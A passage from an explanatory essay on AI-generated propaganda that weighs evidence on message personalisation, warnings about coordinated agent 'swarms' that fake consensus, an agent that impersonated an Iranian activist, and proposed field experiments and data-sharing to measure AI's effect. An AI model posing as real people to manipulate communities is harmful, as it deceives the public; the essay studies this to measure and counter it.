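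There is less evidence that AI improves targeting. GoLaxy promises messages tailored to each individual in its sales material, but nobody has identified a working campaign that does this. Wack and colleagues cite 2024 research that found limits to how much personalising political messages helps language models, and personalisation also added little in the later British experiments. A model may still help by finding the right people to approach, which is a different task from personalising the message.

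Some researchers expect a bigger change from AI agents that work together. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in Science that "swarms" of agents with lasting identities could join communities, adjust to people's reactions and create a false impression of agreement. The experiments on repetition and conversation make this a reasonable worry, because a swarm would combine both. Software for running teams of agents is now widely available, so technical difficulty is no longer a good reason to dismiss the warning. But the closest documented example, the agent that imitated an Iranian activist, still needed people to approve its material, and no one has published a measurement of its effect.

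There is good evidence that AI helps operators produce more content, and that AI text can persuade readers about as well as human-written propaganda does. There is only weak evidence that AI has increased the number of real people who see propaganda, and almost none that it has changed an election. Much of the research covers exposed operations and older models, so it can't rule out either effect.

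### How to isolate AI's contribution

AI's main advantage is cost, so a fair test would compare campaigns with equal budgets instead of equal numbers of articles. Researchers could give two teams $20,000 each to promote the same truthful and harmless cause, such as a local recycling scheme, and let only one use AI. They would randomly assign towns to the AI campaign, the human campaign or no campaign. Then they would record what each team published, how many residents saw it, what residents thought a month later and how many joined the scheme.

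This would test every step of the chain at once. If the AI team published five times as much but no more people joined than with the human team, the extra output would not have helped. Adding a group of towns where the AI team published only as much as the human team would separate the effect of volume from the effect of the writing.

Such a study would have to be large. With 440 people in each of two groups, roughly the size of the DC Weekly survey, researchers can reliably detect a difference of about 9.5 percentage points in a yes-or-no answer. To detect a change from 50 to 50.5 percent, which could decide a close election, they would need about 160,000 people in each group, and more if they assigned whole towns rather than individuals. The result might also not apply to covert propaganda, because a truthful campaign can say openly who is behind it.

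Researchers could also study real operations. If several sites in one network adopted AI at different times, researchers could check whether each site's audience grew after it switched while the others' stayed the same. An event like the Hamas attack would affect all the sites at once, so it couldn't explain that pattern. Researchers could also compare AI and human posts from the same account, on the same subject and in the same week, so that differences in follower counts between accounts wouldn't affect the result.

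Public data aren't enough for either comparison, because outsiders can't reliably tell which short posts are AI-generated or which views came from real people. AI companies have information about which posts their own models generated, and platforms have at least some information about which views were real. For "Fish Food", OpenAI knows which posts ChatGPT wrote and X knows which accounts saw them. The two companies could combine their records for every post by the operation's accounts, including those ChatGPT didn't write, and let independent researchers analyse the result.
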